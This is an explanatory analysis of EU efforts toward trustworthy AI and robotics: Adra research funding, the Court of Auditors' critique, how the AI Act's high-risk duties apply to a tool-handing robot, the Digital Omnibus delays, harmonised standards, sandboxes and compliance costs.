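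General-purpose models could change this. The editors point to GR00T, which Nvidia designed to let humanoid robots understand natural language and mimic human movements. Another example is LLaRA, from researchers at Stony Brook University and the University of Wisconsin-Madison, which combines perception, communication and action in a single learned model. This makes it hard for engineers to test what the robot sees separately from what it does. The editors expect such models to succeed in some tasks and surroundings, while others will need new methods.

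A robot that usually succeeds at its task may still be unsafe. Suppose a humanoid on a production line tries to pack one part a minute and succeeds 96% of the time. It then fails 2.4 times an hour, or 24 million times in 10 million hours. A limit of one dangerous failure in 10 million hours would allow at most one of those 24 million failures to endanger anyone. Most may be harmless, such as a part left in its box, but a trial that counts only successes doesn't measure how many are dangerous.

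The editors expect safe behaviour to become harder to guarantee as robots work alone for longer and in more complex surroundings. They say learned methods typically can't deal with situations nobody anticipated, and don't naturally account for gravity, friction or momentum. They therefore want models of the physical world that let a robot predict the effects of its actions, and methods for identifying tasks and places where the risk is low. They also want the robot to be able to explain its decisions as it works, in the everyday terms of the task, so that an operator can correct it.

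The editors' most promising proposal is to make a robot's body safe instead of relying on its software, which can be very difficult to certify once it contains AI. They suggest light, soft robots that yield when they touch someone. At a given speed, an arm with half the moving mass carries half the energy into a collision.

The editors judge soft robotics rather immature, and for some uses, soft motors are still too weak or too heavy. Soft bodies are also hard to model mathematically, so controlling them may require many sensors and machine learning, which would bring back some of the uncertainty that the design was meant to remove. Softness also does not prevent other errors, such as handing a patient the wrong medicine.

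Adra-e's *Report on WS Period 2* (2025), from the EU-funded project that supports the partnership, covers a workshop series on robots powered by general-purpose AI. Another obstacle is a lack of data. Language models learned from the vast amount of text on the internet, but no comparable data set exists for robot movements, and the report's editors want Europe to start building some.

For the 2026–2027 work programme, Heintz and colleagues recommend long-term investment in what robots can do, whatever technology achieves it, with benchmarks tied to practical tasks. They also call for a "whole systems approach, at least in concept". They complain that the first half of Horizon Europe concentrated only on the areas where AI, data and robotics overlap, and want the second half to strengthen each field separately as well. This slight retreat from the partnership's founding idea may be sensible,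 since a complete system needs good parts, but it makes large shared test sites more important. The editors ask for these too, because end users still struggle to combine components that work well on their own.

### The auditors and the Commission

The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, concluded in May 2024 that the EU had so far achieved little success in developing its AI ecosystem. The auditors examined all EU support for AI since 2018, not only the partnership. They found that the Commission had increased spending on AI research but had not significantly raised private co-financing, and that testing facilities and data spaces had been slow to start.

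According to Science|Business, the auditors calculated that the EU had missed its target of €2 billion for 2021–2022 by €600 million, because Horizon Europe started late. The European Commission put the total for the same two years at more than €3 billion. Its figure includes the Digital Europe programme and relies on a system that tags AI in every part of Horizon Europe, so a broad definition of an AI project probably explains much of the difference between the two figures.

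Good evidence supports the criticism that the work is scattered. The auditors found that no EU body coordinated AI projects across the different programmes. As a result, three EU bodies or programmes each paid for a separate classification of AI without consulting the others. The auditors also found that AI funding under Horizon 2020, the previous research programme, led to 0.65 patent applications per €10 million, compared with an average of 0.87 for the whole programme. Patents are a poor measure of work on trustworthiness, though, because a good way to test a robot may be more useful if its inventors publish it freely.

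The Commission can fairly argue that no auditor could have judged the results of Horizon Europe grants in 2024, because the first grants were due to end only in 2025 or 2026. The audit officially covers the period up to 2022, just after the partnership began. The Commission also noted that Adra had grown to more than 133 members in under three years, and that officials had updated planned calls when generative AI arrived. The 2024 call on explainable and robust AI fits that account, since it includes a passage on generative models.

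Adra's own editors partly agree with the critics. Heintz and colleagues list fragmentation, risk aversion and "a mismatch between funding cycles and the speed of technology" among the causes of Europe's weakness. They describe a new body, the European Robotics Catalyst, whose managers would release money in stages and could end failing projects. But some of the delay has little to do with the EU, as the editors expect that new robots could take more than a decade to reach wide use because buyers need proof that a large investment will pay off.

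### What the monitoring measures

The auditors recommended AI-specific targets and indicators, but the European Commission refused. It argued that such indicators might become irrelevant as the technology changed and would burden grant recipients. It preferred to rely on existing measures, which for Horizon Europe include publications and patents. Three of Digital Europe's fourteen main indicators concern AI, covering investment in test facilities, use of those facilities and the uptake of AI. None of these would show whether an AI system had become safer or fairer. In November 2024 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed with the auditors that measurable targets were needed but insisted that the targets should add no burden.

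The Commission's objection is partly right, since a score on a fixed test of chatbots can be meaningless a year later. It is weaker for robots, because injuries per million hours of work would remain a useful measure whatever software the robots used.

The Commission also told the auditors that Adra and Adra-e monitor how all the partnership's projects contribute to its goals. Adra-e's public record mostly describes activities. Its *Support to partnership projects* (2025) lists an address book among the ways to build a community among the projects. CORDIS's *AI, Data and Robotics ecosystem*, the progress report for January 2024 to June 2025, lists two large forums, 35 newsletters, 15 videos, a robotics roadmap and the selection of an "AI Trust label" among the main achievements. A coordination project should organise events, but the same report also credits Adra-e with having "established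 European leadership", which a count of events and newsletters cannot demonstrate.

Monitoring of the money has a similar weakness, because it relies on figures that the partners report themselves. The European Commission's *Performance of European Partnerships* gives totals for 43 partnerships in many fields: €25 billion of EU funding had attracted €40 billion from partners, or €1.60 for each public euro. In the accompanying factsheet (2024), officials advise caution about these figures for this reason. The Commission told the auditors that it would rely on Adra's own reports to monitor private investment in AI.

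The Commission did accept one recommendation that could help, and promised to send teams a questionnaire between one and four years after their grants end to ask what has become of the results. The answers should show which methods companies have adopted. To find out whether those methods made products more trustworthy, someone would also have to compare accidents, errors or complaints between products that use them and similar products that do not. Heintz and colleagues write that Europe's next research plan still has to provide measures of progress, especially in trustworthy technology.

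## How voluntary requirements became law, and what compliance shows

Horizon Europe's conditions bind only the teams it funds, while the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies to companies and public bodies that sell or use AI systems in the EU. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The most detailed duties concern high-risk systems, and many of these duties resemble the requirements in the Guidelines.

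### From the Guidelines to the Act

In its White Paper of February 2020, the Commission reported that more than 350 organisations had tried out the Guidelines' checklist, and that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. It proposed binding requirements for high-risk uses, covering training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight. The Commission included all of these in its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, and wrote in the attached memorandum that it had derived the minimum requirements from the Guidelines.

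No similar evidence links the Act to the 2020 agenda. The five associations published the agenda seven months after the White Paper, and the main requirements were already public by then.

Parliament and the Council then changed the proposal, for example by adding a chapter on general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). They also listed the seven requirements in recital 27, part of the preamble, which gives the reasons for the law but creates no duties. They called the requirements "non-binding ethical principles" and recommended them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. The recital does not assign the requirements to articles, but most have a fairly clear counterpart in the articles.

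| Requirement | Closest duties for high-risk systems | What Articles 9 to 15 leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: people can understand, override and stop the system | Most rights of the people it affects |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 9 on risk management; Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Little |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10 on the quality of data | Most privacy rules, which are in data protection law |
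| Transparency | Articles 11 to 13 on documentation, logs and instructions | Telling people that they are dealing with a machine (Article 50) |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10: developers look for bias in their data and reduce it | Any limit on unequal results; diverse design teams |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | None | Almost everything |
| Accountability | Articles 11 and 12 on documentation and logs | Quality management (Article 17); compensation for injured people |

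A company could meet all seven of these articles with a system that wastes electricity. Elsewhere, the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document energy use, but it leaves environmental protection for other systems mostly to voluntary codes. A 2025 European technical report on environmentally sustainable AI, listed on Luxembourg's quality portal, Portail Qualité, offers non-binding guidance.

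The Act fills one gap in the 2020 agenda's definition of trustworthiness by assigning each duty to a provider, who develops the system, or a deployer, who uses it.

### The robot at the ladder

The maker of the robot that hands tools to a worker on a ladder must first find out whether its AI is high-risk. Under Article 6(1), AI is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU safety laws in the Act's Annex I, or be such a product itself. The product must also have to be assessed by an outside body before it goes on sale.

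The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for convenience or better performance does not qualify. The software that detects the worker's hand and slows the arm is clearly a safety component. The grip software is meant to hold a screwdriver, not to protect anyone, but it probably qualifies too because a dropped screwdriver could injure someone under the ladder.

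The requirement for an outside assessment comes from the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027, according to a legislative update by AREA (2026), a European trade association for refrigeration and air conditioning. A maker must have a machine assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to do this, if the machine's safety functions rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is unclear whether this wording covers a network that was trained before sale and has not changed since. The maker could argue that such a network no longer evolves. If that argument were accepted, the robot might not need an outside assessment, in which case its AI would not be high-risk under Article 6(1).

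When a robot needs assessment by a notified body, the maker must assess the risks over the machine's whole life, including any changes in behaviour it is meant to learn. The robot must stay within its defined task and space, record data on its safety-related decisions, and let people correct it at any time. The maker must also address the risk of contact and the psychological stress of working beside the machine. The technical file has to cover the system's abilities and limits, its data, and how the maker developed and tested it. The notified body examines the design, and the maker then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. National authorities can inspect machines already on sale and order unsafe ones off the market.

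Under the original AI Act, this maker would also have had to meet Articles 9 to 15 directly from August 2027. The European Parliament and Council removed this second set of requirements by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The robot's AI can still be high-risk, but most of the Act no longer applies to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The added requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

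An article in Social Europe attributes the change to sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry, and objects that it leaves AI-specific safety rules for workers pending. The French body EUROGIP points out that the existing health and safety requirements remain fully applicable. Both points are fair, since a robot that crushes hands is already illegal, but its maker has no specific duty to check whether its training pictures include workers in gloves until the new requirements apply. The change delays that duty by up to a year compared with the original timetable.

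### The position in December 2026

| Rules | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| A sandbox in every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

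No company has to meet Articles 9 to 15 yet. A ninth ban, on systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026.

The later dates allow more systems to escape the high-risk duties, which do not apply to systems already on sale unless their design changes significantly. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council explain that selling one unit before the duties apply also exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without meeting Articles 9 to 15. Frequent updates will limit this exemption for some products. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

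The main official reason for the delay was missing standards. A harmonised standard turns a legal phrase such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into something an engineer can check. In May 2023, the Commission requested the standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations whose joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them. According to European Parliament Research, they missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the organisations gave six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts. They also agreed to skip the final formal vote on a draft that passes its public enquiry.

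The Commission checks a finished standard against the Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and those who follow the standard gain a presumption of compliance only once it is referenced in the EU's Official Journal. Only EN 18286, on quality management, has reached that stage. The Commission cited it on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity were still in development that month.

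EN 18286 supports Article 17, which concerns how a company organises its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect in announcing that it "changes everything". The standard can help show that the robot's maker has a testing procedure, but not that the robot detects gloved hands. None of Articles 9 to 15 has a harmonised standard of its own yet.

### Research and sandboxes

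The Act does not cover AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale, but not tests in real-world conditions. A Horizon Europe team can therefore try a self-driving wheelchair in a mock hospital corridor without meeting the high-risk requirements. It would need to recheck the rules before moving the trial to a working ward.

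The 2020 agenda called for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests a product for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities. Under the Act, the authorities cannot fine a company for breaking the Act if it follows the plan and their guidance in good faith, but the company must still pay for any damage it causes. Sandboxes can include supervised tests in real conditions. The Commission's AI Office may also set up a sandbox, and small firms would get priority access to it.

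The best evidence on sandboxes comes from British finance. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) compared young firms that entered the financial regulator's sandbox with similar firms that had not. Those that entered raised about 15% more capital over the next two years. That suggests sandboxes help small firms find investors, but it doesn't show that their products became safer.

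Robot makers may have to wait for this help. For products in Section B of Annex I, the sandbox rules apply only once the relevant product law contains the AI requirements, and the Machinery Regulation does not yet contain them. The Omnibus lets member states allow real-world tests of such products outside sandboxes but does not require them to.

### Automating compliance

Heintz and colleagues made research and tools for compliance the sixth priority of the 2025–2027 agenda, to automate part of the work. Several of the Act's duties suit automation. The Act already requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Software could also assemble a technical file from development records, repeat tests for bias and robustness after every update, and warn the maker when a change is large enough to need a new assessment. For a robot that keeps learning, such tools would be a small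 step towards the run-time certification that the 2020 agenda proposed.

Other duties need judgement, such as the provider's duty under Article 9 to decide whether the risk that remains after all precautions is acceptable. A program cannot decide how much risk a worker should bear for a faster handover. Automation could also make paperwork easier to produce without improving the product. A language model can write a convincing risk assessment for a robot that nobody has tested, so an automatically generated file is good evidence only if each statement in it links to the result of a test that an inspector can repeat.

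### Do clear rules create trust?

The European Commission says on its *AI Act* page that the law "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer". Juergen Mueller of the software company SAP makes a similar argument in his endorsement at the start of the 2020 agenda of BDVA, CLAIRE, ELLIS, EurAI and euRobotics. He writes that respect for European values and legal standards will support the social acceptance on which AI's success depends.

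The economic version of this argument is stronger. A hospital usually cannot tell a careful supplier of diagnostic software from a careless one. If it pays both the same price, the careful supplier loses money on its extra testing and may leave the market. A common set of requirements, with penalties for false claims, protects the careful supplier. It also means companies don't have to satisfy 27 national laws.

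In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey, Ward and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems, 70% thought regulation necessary and 43% considered existing laws adequate. But a survey taken at one time cannot show whether a law would raise trust, or whether people would then buy more AI products. The enterprises in the Commission's 2020 survey mostly named obstacles other than a lack of trust.

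### Do heavy rules hold back small firms?

The same agenda contains the opposite view. Natalie Samovich of AIOTI, an industry alliance for connected devices, called for "lowering regulation barriers". Peter Werkhoven of the Dutch research organisation TNO wanted governments to set goals. He warned that if they only prescribe what AI may do, its potential will stay limited to what people can already do.

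The main worry about small firms is fixed costs. In 2021 the Commission estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average €170,000 high-risk system, and that checks would add another €3,000 to €7,500. Together these come to between 5% and 9% of the system's cost. Renda, Arroyo, Fanni and colleagues (2021), in their *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, put the cost of a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000. For a start-up with one product, that is more than the product costs. A company with 50 such products would pay about €4,000 to €7,000 per product.

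These figures are estimates based on hours of work and wages, because no firm had yet complied with the Act. Benjamin Mueller (2021) of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, used the same study in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* to predict a total cost of €31 billion over five years. Researchers from the original study objected that he had overstated the costs, partly because many firms already have quality management systems.

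The total also depends on how many systems are high-risk. The Commission expected 5% to 15%. In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI assessed 106 business systems in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*. It rated 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, but could not classify the other 40% with confidence. That uncertainty may burden a small firm without lawyers as much as the duties do.

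Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 websites when an earlier EU law, the data protection regulation, took effect in 2018. Within a week the sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers. They dropped small suppliers more often, so concentration in that market rose by 17%. The study shows that a rule that applies to all firms can favour the largest, although most of the overall effect had faded by the end of the year and web technology suppliers differ from robot makers.

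Lawmakers have partly accepted the criticism. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council acknowledge "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected", and they let small and medium-sized firms use simpler documentation. But they blame delays in issuing standards and setting up national authorities, not the requirements themselves. A firm may spend more on compliance when it has to guess what "robust" means than when it has to meet a demanding but clear test, so faster standards could help small firms more than weaker requirements would.

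### Does compliance make a system trustworthy?

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, argue that the EU has confused trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Under the Act, a system is in effect trustworthy enough for the market once its risks are acceptable. But experts can find a risk acceptable while the people exposed to it have good reasons for distrust, such as past mistreatment by the agency that uses the system. After reviewing research on trust in public-sector AI, they conclude that it is uncertain whether regulation will produce the trust the EU hopes for, and that people may trust AI more or less than it deserves.

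In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) argue that much of the real rule-making about what is acceptable moves to private standards bodies. These bodies have little experience with fundamental rights, and civil society has little influence over them.

If JTC 21 writes one measure of fairness into a standard on bias, it makes a political choice for the whole EU. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and 60 in the first group and 30 in the second are qualified. A tool that picks exactly the qualified applicants accepts 60% of the first group and 30% of the second. A tool that accepts 45 people from each group gives both the same acceptance rate, but it rejects 15 qualified people from the first and accepts 15 unqualified people from the second. An engineer who calculates both results still cannot say which is fair.

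The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained about the EU's AI standards process, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe*. It objected that the standards bodies did not have to disclose who their experts were, and that the Commission had failed to ensure a balance of interests. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, recorded the Commission's reply that the committee shares its minutes and participant lists only with participants. She closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, but asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, 2026, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*).

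Defenders of the system can answer that someone has to settle the details, and members of parliament cannot write test procedures for cameras. Companies may also prove compliance without following a harmonised standard, and the Commission can refuse to cite a bad one. These safeguards work best for technical matters such as cybersecurity. They are weaker for fairness, because small firms can seldom afford to depart from the standard, and outsiders cannot easily challenge choices that were never explained to them.

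Nobody can test how much compliance makes systems safer until the high-risk duties apply. From December 2027, authorities could compare errors and complaints for hiring tools that meet Articles 9 to 15 with those for older tools that the transitional rule exempts. The older tools may also be technically worse, so compliance might not explain all of the difference.
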